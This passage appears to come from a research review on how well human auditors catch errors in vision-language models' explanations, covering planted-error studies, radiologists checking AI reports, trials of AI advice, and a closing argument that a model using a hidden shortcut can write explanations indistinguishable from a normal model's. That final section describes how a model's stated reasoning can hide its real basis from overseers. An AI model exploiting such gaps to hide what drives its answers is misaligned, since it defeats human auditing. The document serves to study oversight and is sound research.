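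The hit-rate intervals are probably too narrow, because the auditor share is likely to be larger than 5% for hit rates. An auditor who flags readily does better on flawed items and worse on clean ones, so differences in readiness to flag partly cancel out in overall accuracy. They do not cancel out in a hit rate, which covers only flawed items.

When two groups judge the same items, an item that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between them. The last two rows assume that both groups score around 70% and share three-quarters of the variation in item difficulty. Under these assumptions, the number of auditors matters most. Detecting a five-point difference with 120 items would take more than 160 auditors in each group.

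Hillis and Schartz show the same pattern in their MRI example. Eight radiologists reading 134 patients under both conditions give 80% power, with 2,144 readings in all. Comparing two separate groups with the same power takes 20 radiologists, ten in each group, and 2,700 readings of 135 patients. A researcher comparing radiologists with machine-learning specialists has to use separate groups. A researcher comparing two ways of presenting an explanation should have the same auditors try both, on different items or at least four weeks apart.

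A non-significant result in a test of hidden shortcuts is not enough to show that auditors do no better than chance. In the MRI study, the difference in AUC was not significant (p = 0.052), but its confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088, so a difference large enough to matter was still possible. Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend reporting the interval. To show that auditors' accuracy is within five percentage points of 50%, a builder needs about 384 independent judgements. With 120 items and the usual shares, that takes 60 auditors. Eight would be enough if the auditors were all guessing, because they wouldn't differ in skill, but the builder can't know this before running the test.

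## Finding errors that are visible in the explanation

People find some kinds of visible errors much more often than others. In the study by Park and colleagues, crowd workers caught most of the contradictions and invented details but only 39% of the omissions.

Those workers were not experts, and they were judging everyday morality. Most of the evidence on experts comes from a related task, finding planted errors in radiology reports. These reports differ from explanations because they list findings without arguing from them to an answer.

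### Planting errors in moral arguments

Park and colleagues drew 400 scenarios from MORALISE, a benchmark that pairs images with short descriptions of someone's conduct. Half were labeled "acceptable" and half "unacceptable". The researchers chose moral questions because they expected flawed reasoning to be especially hard to notice there. Readers cannot look up the right answer, and their own opinions may incline them to accept a weak argument.

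GPT-4V wrote a chain of reasoning for each of the two possible verdicts on every scenario. GPT-5.2 screened the chains for errors, and two people then checked all 800. They agreed on 96.6%, and most disagreements were about whether a step was missing. The researchers replaced any chain that failed the checks.

To plant an error, they had a model identify the sentences that mattered most to the verdict, then made one small edit. For an omission, they deleted one of these sentences and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to deny its original claim. For an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the image nor the text supported. The workers answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"

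### How the verdict affects what people flag

Workers reported more errors when the model's verdict went against the benchmark's label, whether or not the chain contained an error.

| Chain of thought | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues suggest that some workers took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning.

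Some of the 27% may not be false alarms. A reader who rejects a verdict even though every step towards it seems valid has to reject one of the premises, and she could reasonably call that premise an error. Geometry problems avoid this difficulty because everyone accepts the same premises.

Workers who missed an error rated the model almost as highly as those who read a reasoning chain without errors. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for error-free chains. Workers who reported an error in a flawed chain rated their agreement at 3.30 and their trust at 1.99. Disliking the model's verdict could have led workers both to report an error and to give low ratings.

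The researchers also counted the workers who missed an error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. These were 27.5% of the workers shown an explanation with an omission, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The paper's appendix gives the omission figure as 42% with correct verdicts and 35% with incorrect ones, which cannot average to 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both versions, but the exact rate is uncertain.

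### Confident wording

Park and colleagues changed the tone of a reasoning chain by swapping a few words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident versions used "definitely" or "without doubt". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, so length cannot explain differences in how people responded.

Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. In the researchers' statistical model, confident wording reduced the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording.

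The paper describes this as a drop in error detection, but the percentages appear to include clean chains. The percentages average 46%, close to the average across all four kinds of chain (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). Confident wording could therefore have led workers to miss more errors, raise fewer false alarms, or both. If they did both, they may only have become less willing to flag chains.

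The drop was largest for omissions, so experts probably did catch fewer errors. Determining whether their ability to detect errors also fell would require the false-alarm rate for each tone. Either way, a confident model will receive fewer flags than a hesitant one that makes the same mistakes, so comparing the two by number of flags would favour the confident one.

Confident wording is also common. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of six VLMs to each of three prompts. Between 35% and 50% of responses contained markers of certainty, and between 24% and 48% contained hedges. Two of the three prompts asked the model to state how certain it was, so these rates may differ in ordinary use.

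### Why missing steps are hard to notice

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the image. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument needs and then notice what is missing.

Suppose the explanation in the collapsed-lung case reads: "The edge of the right lung is visible as a thin line. Air has therefore collected around the right lung." Both sentences are true, but a fold of skin can produce a similar line on an X-ray. The original explanation ruled this out by noting the absence of lung markings beyond the line. A radiologist would know to check for them, but someone without medical training would probably not realise that anything was missing.

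Something similar happens when software fails to mark a lesion on a mammogram. According to the AuntMinnie radiology news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at those images. Although a missing mark differs from a missing premise, both leave the reader with no reason to look in the right place.

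The detection rate may also have been low because the workers thought a missing step was too obvious to mention, since people routinely leave obvious premises out of their arguments. Park and colleagues raise this objection and reply that readers who fill in a missing step may accept it without asking whether it is justified, which is risky whether the model reasoned badly or was merely being brief.

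This is a good answer for explanations in ordinary use, where the unstated premise may be false, but it is a less convincing defence of the 39% figure. The deleted sentences came from chains that people had checked, so they were presumably true, and a worker who mentally filled one in ended up with a sound argument. The question also asked about "a factual or logical error", and a true argument with a missing step may not seem to contain either.

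The study limits this problem in two ways. The researchers deleted sentences that the verdict depended on, and they report that omissions still stood out when they excluded borderline cases. But the result doesn't distinguish readers who missed the gap from readers who noticed it and thought it harmless. A follow-up could ask workers to write down any missing step and say whether it is true. It should include some chains in which the missing premise is false, because auditors most need to catch those omissions.

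### How often models leave steps out

Missing steps are a bigger problem if they are common. Park and colleagues had six VLMs explain their verdicts on 200 scenarios and used GPT-5.2 to label the errors. They report that omissions were the most common error for all six models, accounting for roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning chains.

That figure is inconsistent with a later check in the same paper. When the researchers varied the prompt given to GPT-5.2, one of the six models, they found an error of any kind in only 19% to 26% of its chains. The larger percentages are therefore more likely to be shares of the errors than of all chains.

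The labelling method may also have inflated the count. In a separate test, the labelling prompt flagged errors in 20% of chains that people had confirmed were clean. Many of these false reports probably concern omissions, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed mainly about subtle omissions when they judged the clean chains.

Two people reviewed a subset of the labels and reached 92% agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. Omissions may well be the most common error, but the paper's figures don't reliably show how often they occur.

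### Giving the task to models

The researchers asked the same six VLMs to find the planted errors, using the question the workers had answered. The models caught 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. Like the workers, every model did worst on omissions.

Even with repeated attempts, a model missed most omissions. In a test with five attempts at each of 50 reasoning chains per kind of error, it identified contradictions on every attempt, invented details on 95.6% of attempts, and omissions on 28.4%. Over the five attempts, it caught only 42% of the omissions at least once. With the same 28.4% chance of catching each omission on every attempt, it would have caught 81%, so it was missing many of the same omissions each time.

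Changing the instructions helped much more, as the d′ scores for omissions showed. The instructions also affected the other two errors.

| Instruction to the model | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Use these definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
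| Also check for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The model was worse at catching the other two errors with the instruction aimed at omissions than with the definitions. Park and colleagues suggest that it had started to over-report omissions.

The instruction aimed at omissions caught more of them, but in practice a larger share of its flags would be wrong. If one chain in ten had a missing premise and the rest had no errors, 17% of flags would be correct with that instruction, compared with 30% with the definitions.

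The workers saw only the general question, without definitions. If people respond to definitions as the model did, much of the workers' difficulty with omissions came from not knowing that a missing step counted as an error. The researchers tried the three instructions only on models, so the 39% may underestimate what even untrained readers could do after a short briefing.

### Naming the kind of error

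*MMErroR* contains 1,997 reasoning chains with exactly one error each, and the main task is to identify which of four kinds it is. The model may have misread the image, misunderstood the question, used the wrong background knowledge or reasoned badly. In one example, the model reads the base and height of a triangle correctly but multiplies them without halving the result, which is a knowledge error.

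The questions and images came from existing benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, biology and physics. GPT-5 received the image, the question and the right answer, then wrote a plausible chain of reasoning that contained one error and ended in a wrong answer.

Six professors and 14 doctoral students then spent 23 days checking 10,000 of these chains. In each of three rounds, a different expert inspected each remaining chain and rejected it if the error was incoherent, mislabelled or ambiguous. The first round left 3,929 chains, the second 3,239 and the third 3,148. At least two linguistics experts then scored the remaining chains for clarity and coherence, which reduced the set to 1,997.

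The second round rejected 18% of the chains that had passed the first, and the third rejected only 3% of the remainder. Relying on a single expert to check planted errors is likely to leave many bad items.

Human experts identified the correct type of error 76.2% of the time in one reported result and 89.5% in another. The paper doesn't report who the experts were, how many took part, or what distinguishes the two results. Without the number of experts, readers can't tell how precise the scores are or whether they would hold for other experts.

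The best of the 12 VLMs tested, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, scored 66.65%. Three scored below 44%, which is what a model would get by always choosing the most common label, "knowledge error".

The experts would probably score lower on errors that arise naturally. The checkers had already removed ambiguous cases, and every chain had a single error, whereas a real mistake may lead to others. The task also doesn't test whether experts can tell if a chain contains an error, because they already know that it does.

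The benchmark's second task, which adds the option "No Error", is closer to an audit, but the published results for it cover only models. Gemini's score fell to 61.4% on this task, and that of LLaMA-4-Maverick, a weaker model, fell from 39.5% to 18.1%. *MMErroR* therefore suggests that experts are fairly good at classifying an error once they know it exists, but it doesn't estimate how often they would have noticed it.

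### Radiologists looking for planted errors in reports

Planting errors in medical reports is a more direct way to test whether specialists notice them. These reports are only a partial substitute for explanations, because the planted errors can be false findings, missing findings or the wrong side of the body, but are usually not bad inferences. An expert who is good at correcting reports may still accept a weak argument built on correct findings.

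Three studies planted errors in reports and measured what radiologists did with them, but each gave the radiologists something different to check the text against. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a proofreading test. In *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared altered reports with correct ones. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), radiologists used the scans to correct drafts.

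| | RSNA | Corbière and colleagues | Acosta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6 radiologists, including 2 residents | 4 radiologists, 2 for each report | 1 radiologist and 2 residents |
| Source of the text | Hospital reports | A language model's rewrites of hospital reports | GPT-4 drafts based on original reports |
| Planted errors | 150 in 100 of 200 reports | 1,072 in 284 of 300 reports | 1 to 3 in half of the drafts |
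| What readers checked the text against | Nothing but the text | A correct report | The CT scan |
| Errors caught | 80% to 89% | Roughly 70% (estimate) | No hit rate |

In the proofreading test, the two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and the two attending physicians, who are qualified specialists, caught 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The errors included spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, omissions and insertions, so a careful reader could catch some of them without knowing what the image showed. These figures also don't include false-alarm rates.

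The drafts used by Corbière and colleagues are closer to a VLM's output because a language model wrote them. It rewrote each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports in three versions, with up to seven planted errors per version. Two radiologists read each version beside the original report, without knowing which errors the researchers had planted, and listed every error they found.

The radiologists made 600 readings and listed 1,582 errors. Each planted error appeared in two readings, which gave 2,144 chances to find one, and the number of errors listed is 74% of that total. The radiologists also listed 3 errors in 32 readings of versions with no planted errors. If they listed unplanted errors at the same rate in the other readings, their hit rate was about 71%. This is only an estimate, because it compares totals and does not match each listed error to a planted one.

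At most 3 of the 32 readings of clean versions (9%) produced a false alarm. With so few readings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%, even if the readings were independent.

A reader who has the original report can find omissions by comparing the two texts, so she doesn't have to think of the missing findings herself. Even then, omissions seem to have been harder to agree on than invented findings. The researchers measured how similarly two radiologists ranked the reports by number of errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.82 for invented findings and 0.66 for missing ones.

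The radiologists agreed less on the number of clinically significant errors (0.40) than on the total number of errors (0.69). The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists gave that rating to only 29% of the errors they listed. Auditors asked to report only serious flaws would therefore give less consistent answers than auditors asked to report all flaws.

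Only Acosta and colleagues had readers check the text against the images, as an auditor of a VLM would. Three readers edited 30 GPT-4 drafts and wrote 29 other reports from a standard template. Another radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found 0.27 per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template. The difference could easily be due to chance.

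These averages amount to about 8 errors in the 30 edited drafts. If about 15 of those drafts had at least one planted error each, and all the planted errors were clinically significant, the readers corrected at least about half of them. They may have corrected nearly all of them, since the readers also made errors when they started from the template, and most of the 8 errors could be their own. With three readers and 20 scans, the study shows that radiologists can correct many planted errors but is too small to show how many they miss.

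In a fourth study, *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-written chest X-ray reports with the model's own errors left in, and made 369 distinct corrections. Only 74 of these (20%) were made by more than one radiologist. If each radiologist had independently caught 70% of a fixed set of errors, about 80% of the errors caught would have been caught by at least two of them.

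Such a low overlap suggests that radiologists miss many errors, or that many of their corrections are matters of judgement. Differences in judgement must explain some of it, because the overlap was even lower (15%) for the original reports. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity, but they may make radiologists look more consistent than they would be with a model's own mistakes.

### Whether experience and training help

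In the proofreading test, the senior radiologists caught about nine percentage points more errors than the attending physicians. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review that describes the same study, gives the 80.0% figure for residents too. Detection therefore did not rise steadily with experience. Each level had two readers, so the senior radiologists may have done better because those two people were unusually careful.

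A larger study found a clearer effect of experience when an AI gave wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

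The suggestions were ratings without reasons, so the readers had no argument to inspect. Still, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly, which suggests that experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong answer.

Experience in radiology is also different from training in auditing. Neither Park and colleagues nor *MMErroR* compared people with and without such training. In *MMErroR*, worked examples did help models name errors. On a sample of 200 chains, four examples raised LLaMA-4-Maverick's score from 39.5% to 47.0% but Gemini's only from 66.5% to 68.5%. If people are similar, novices would gain more than experts from practice items. Definitions of errors might help both, because even an expert can't report a missing step as an error unless she knows it counts as one.

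## What medical experts do with explanations of images

Doctors have worked with models' explanations of medical images in two kinds of study. In grading studies, they are given the right answer and mark the explanations as sound or flawed, which shows what kinds of flaws explanations contain. In decision studies, they are shown an explanation while they diagnose patients, and researchers record whether they follow it to see how explanations influence them. None of the studies below measured how many known flaws doctors catch and how many sound explanations they wrongly flag.

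### Grading explanations with the answer in hand

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the flaws the graders found are still instructive.

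GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer, in three separate sections. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each question had only one grader, who could see the journal's answer and explanation.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians had earlier answered 77.8% correctly from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But they found a flaw in at least one section of GPT-4V's explanation for 35.5% of its right answers (60 of 169). They found flaws in the image description for 27.2% of right answers, in the reasoning for 12.4% and in the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions shown at different angles had the same cause. In another, it chose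 the right answer without giving a sound reason for excluding a similar condition, an omission like those that crowd workers usually missed.

A second group of physicians regraded the 34 internal medicine questions. Their agreement with the original grades, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions, where flaws were most common. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how strictly the physicians graded, since "partially correct" included descriptions that missed only minor details.

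Results like these show that right answers can come with flawed explanations, but not how often a doctor would miss the flaws, because the physicians' grades are the only record of which explanations were flawed. The physicians reported flaws in 35.5% of the explanations. If they caught 60% of the flawed explanations and never faulted a sound one, the true share would be 59%. If they caught 90% but also faulted 20% of the sound ones, it would be 22%. They could also compare GPT-4V's account of each case with an expert's, which an auditor would not normally have.

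In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians across nine specialties who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations for its correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.92). The researchers suggest that the two abilities may be related. But each specialty had only one physician, so the pattern could also come from differences between the questions or in how strictly each physician graded.

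In one part of *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closer to an audit. For 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students, they showed graders GPT-4V's explanation alongside one written by doctors. They did not tell the graders the source of each explanation or whether GPT-4V was right. The graders were a doctor with 35 years' experience, a nurse with two years' experience and a third-year medical student.

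The graders preferred the doctors' explanation for 47 of the 55 questions that GPT-4V got wrong and 19 of the 95 it got right. Counting each of these preferences as a flag on GPT-4V's explanation gives a hit rate of 85%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a rescaled score of 0.65. That is encouraging, but the task was easier than an audit because the two explanations supported different answers whenever GPT-4V was wrong, so a grader could choose between them just by deciding which answer was right. The score also measures how well the graders rejected wrong answers, which may differ from how well they found flawed reasoning.

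GPT-4V's main weakness here was also in reading images. The graders found that 42 of the 55 wrong answers misread the image, 25 contained a faulty inference and 10 included invented information. Wrong answers interpreted the image at least as often as right ones (51 of 55, compared with 80 of 95). When the researchers added a short hint written by an expert, which typically described the image, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 63% to 86%.

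### Comparing models' reasoning with radiologists' own

Sharma and colleagues compared more recent models with doctors. For the CheXthought dataset, released in April 2026, 501 doctors in 71 countries explained their reasoning aloud and traced the relevant parts of each chest film with a cursor. They produced 103,592 accounts of 50,312 films.

The researchers selected 300 films, half of them normal, and asked three vision-language models to reason about them in the same format as the doctors. Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset rated every account from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from a doctor.

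| Average rating | Doctors | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Evidence supports the conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Puts findings in the right place | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |

The doctors' accounts scored highest on every measure. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were weakest at locating findings, and their scores for this fell to 3.42 and 2.96 on abnormal films.

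The comparison probably favours the doctors. They could open the film's original report after about two minutes, and half of their readings took more than five. Another 20 radiologists reviewed the accounts before the researchers used them. The raters may have recognised some transcripts of speech as human, even with all names removed.

Average ratings also don't show how many false statements the raters noticed. A score of 4.19 for factual correctness could mean that most accounts were faultless and a few were badly wrong, or that most contained a small mistake. On some measures, the raters were within one point of each other only 45% of the time.

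Ratings also cannot show whether an explanation depended on the film. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues blacked out the part of each film that showed the abnormality and asked the models again. MedGemma 1.5 still reported the abnormality in 47% of cases overall and 75% of cases with a collapsed lung.

### Where readers disagree

An auditor can reliably flag a false observation only if experts agree on what the X-ray shows. In CheXthought, agreement between readers depended strongly on the finding, with a kappa of 0.92 for collapsed lungs, 0.90 for fluid around the lungs, 0.70 for fractures and only 0.30 for pneumonia. An auditor who flags a claim of pneumonia as false may be rejecting a reading that many of her colleagues would accept.

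The kappa of 0.92 for collapsed lungs is surprisingly high. Single readers in the study by Duggan and colleagues reached only 0.37 on a similar scale. The CheXthought readers could consult the same report, which may have made their conclusions more alike. But the high kappa is hard to reconcile with two other results. The readers mentioned only 55% of the collapsed lungs recorded in the reports, and on a separate set of 300 films, the researchers reported 37.6% disagreement about collapsed lungs, the highest rate among nine findings.

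Doctors' wording was also a poor guide to whether they agreed with the original report. In 54.3% of accounts, the doctor either sounded confident and agreed with the report or hedged and disagreed with it. In 23.0%, the doctor sounded confident but disagreed, and in the remaining 22.7%, the doctor hedged but agreed. The report is only one radiologist's reading, so a confident doctor who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

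Sharma and colleagues then trained a VLM to predict from a film alone how much doctors would disagree. On average, the model predicted 36.0% disagreement and the observed rate was 31.8%, which the researchers describe as closely aligned. Such predictions could help a hospital decide which explanations need a second auditor.

However, a model can predict the average level of disagreement well without identifying which films doctors disagree about. Across the nine findings for which the paper gives both figures, predicted disagreement tended to be lower where actual disagreement was higher (correlation −0.34). Guessing 36% disagreement for every finding would have been more accurate, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points instead of 6.1.

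The model was much better at predicting where AI systems would disagree with doctors. For the same nine findings, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement rates was 0.91. Nine averages are still weak evidence about individual films, but this version of the tool looks more useful to an auditor.

Comparing several AI systems would be a less reliable check. On collapsed lungs, the systems disagreed with each other 20.9% of the time but with doctors 34.0% of the time, so an auditor who took agreement between the systems as confirmation would sometimes accept a shared mistake.

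### Diagnosing with the explanation in view

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, to work without advice or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The 20 cases came from the Image Challenge, but the radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% interval) |
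|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no reasoning | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given a list. The lists were the longest advice and helped least, so length alone does not explain the result. The groups rated the advice about equally helpful.

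The gain over no advice is the best supported result. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, specialist expertise and computer skills, that gain remained, but the advantage over the other two kinds of advice was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it did. They argue that a radiologist who can see the model's reasoning steps can compare them with her own knowledge, then follow sound advice and override flawed advice. Their evidence is adherence, the share of radiologists' diagnoses that matched GPT-4's. When GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, they counted a match with the first one.

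| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group followed wrong advice much less often than the list group. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. That may be part of the explanation, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list, so doctors didn't have to look beyond the list to find it.

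The plain-diagnosis group is a better comparison for testing whether reasoning helps, because it also received a single diagnosis. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, its radiologists followed the advice 30.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as those in the step-by-step group. There is therefore no evidence here that seeing the steps helped radiologists reject wrong advice, although each group had only a few wrong cases, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

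The accuracy figures also support this. The adherence percentages imply that the step-by-step group followed a correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 340 of its 460 diagnoses (73.9%), and the plain-diagnosis group in 320 of 480 (66.7%). This 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole difference in accuracy between the groups. Correct diagnoses made against wrong advice contributed almost nothing to it. The step-by-step group did better because GPT-4 gave it the right diagnosis in one more case and because it followed right diagnoses slightly more often.

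Radiologists who overrode wrong advice did not always find the right diagnosis. The paper reports that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, which means that at most 27 of the step-by-step group's 64 diagnoses that differed from wrong advice were correct.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's accuracy. In a model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two advised groups. When they kept only cases where the advice was equally good in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The advised groups were right about 90% to 96% of the time on the remaining cases, so the advice was almost certainly right too, which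 leaves little chance to test whether radiologists catch errors.

A flawed explanation had little effect on whether the step-by-step group accepted a right diagnosis. Adherence was 94.0% when the explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was right. The paper may have swapped these two figures. It reports 94.0% accuracy for this group on the cases where everything was right in every format, and these appear to be the same eight cases that the table lists at 90.8%. In the other two groups, adherence was 9 to 13 points lower when the explanation was flawed, but the figure for the plain-diagnosis group appears to come from only two cases.

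The trial's adherence measure shows whether radiologists in the step-by-step group followed the advice, but they may have done so after noticing its flaws. One of the trial's patients was a 59-year-old woman who had a mass in her blind right eye and tumours elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed melanoma that had spread from the eye. In a step headed "Pathological Confirmation", it mentioned that surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but the case description did not include the pathology results. A radiologist could notice that nothing had been confirmed and still diagnose melanoma, and the trial would count her as following the advice.

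Overriding wrong advice doesn't prove that a radiologist detected the error in the explanation either. The radiologist may have ignored the text, or misread the scan and reached a different wrong diagnosis. To measure detection, the researchers would have had to ask radiologists to judge the explanation as well as give a diagnosis.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong diagnoses

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 examined how the quality of an explanation affects whether doctors accept it. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a team at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses, first alone and then with suggestions and reasons from one of two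 randomly assigned AI systems.

One system used GPT-5 with radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The other used GPT-4o with the images themselves and was right in 27%. The descriptions probably helped, but we can't tell how much because the models also differed. Radiologists had already read the images for GPT-5, whereas a VLM has to read them itself, so any flaws in GPT-5's explanations were more likely to be bad inferences than false observations.

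Better explanations made readers more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. They multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71 and the odds of accepting a right one by 1.27 (equivalently, they multiplied the odds of rejecting a right one by 0.79). Readers who would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, for example, would accept 53%.

In one case, a woman's chest wall mass was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The AI wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers who saw the suggestion accepted it. In another case, three of five readers were wrong on their own, but all five gave the right diagnosis after seeing a correct suggestion with an explanation that scored 5.

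The researchers did not assign explanation quality at random, so its link with accepting wrong suggestions may have another cause. A model can probably argue better for a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one, and readers would be more likely to accept such a diagnosis even without an explanation. Testing the effect of the writing itself would require strong and weak explanations for the same wrong diagnosis.

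The Seoul results don't directly contradict the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, because theTrial compared advice with and without step-by-step reasoning, while the Seoul team compared better explanations with worse ones. Still, the Seoul results weaken the case that good reasoning protects doctors from wrong advice, and the trial offers little evidence that it does.

In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The odds ratio was 0.54, which would lower an acceptance rate of 40% to 26%. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis were also less likely to accept one (odds ratio 0.80).

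A 2026 breast imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a larger effect among 20 residents. Advanced residents' odds of following a wrong AI estimate were 0.09 times those of residents early in training. If early-stage residents followed half of the wrong estimates, advanced residents would follow about 8% (95% interval roughly 3% to 23%). However, the residents judged risk estimates, not written reasoning.

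Experts may resist wrong advice because they already know the diagnosis, not because they find the flaw in the explanation. In the 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4V got 38 questions wrong. Before grading its responses, the physicians had answered 28 of those correctly from memory and 35 with references. Doctors who formed their own diagnosis with references could have rejected most of GPT-4V's wrong answers without reading its reasoning, though seeing a persuasive wrong explanation first might have changed some of their minds. Knowing the diagnosis would not have helped them find the flawed explanations that accompanied 60 of GPT-4V's right answers, because their own diagnosis would usually have agreed with GPT-4V's.

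## Finding hidden shortcuts

Knowing the diagnosis doesn't help a radiologist find a hidden shortcut either. In the chest-drain case, the model answers correctly and describes the lung edge accurately, but it answers yes because it detected the drain.

### Why closer reading doesn't help

The argument that no reader could detect this shortcut has two premises.

1. An auditor's verdict depends only on what she sees (the image, the question, the explanation and the answer) and on what she already knows.

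2. For the same image and question, a model that uses the shortcut and a normal model write the same explanation and give the same answer.

If both premises hold, the auditor flags the two models' explanations equally often, so her rescaled score is 0 however expert she is.

The first premise allows for outside knowledge. Suppose the auditor has read that image classifiers often rely on drains, so she flags every explanation of a film that shows one. If both models explain the same film, she will flag both explanations, which is no better than guessing. But if every shortcut item shows a drain and no clean control does, she will get a perfect score without learning anything about either model. The test's builder should therefore have both models explain the same films.

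The second premise is rarely exactly true. A model's wording varies from one run to the next, so what matters is how often each model would write each text. Let S(t) be the chance that the shortcut model writes text t, including its answer, and N(t) the chance that the normal model does. The best rescaled score that any auditor could get on this image is

highest possible H − F = ½ × Σ |S(t) − N(t)|

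where the sum covers every possible text. It is 0 if the models write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. If the shortcut model mentions the drain in 10% of its explanations and otherwise writes just as the normal model does, the limit is 0.10, or a balanced accuracy of 55%.

Real auditors may fall well short of the limit. If the shortcut model wrote slightly shorter sentences, the formula would count that as a difference, but nobody would know that short sentences were a sign of a drain.

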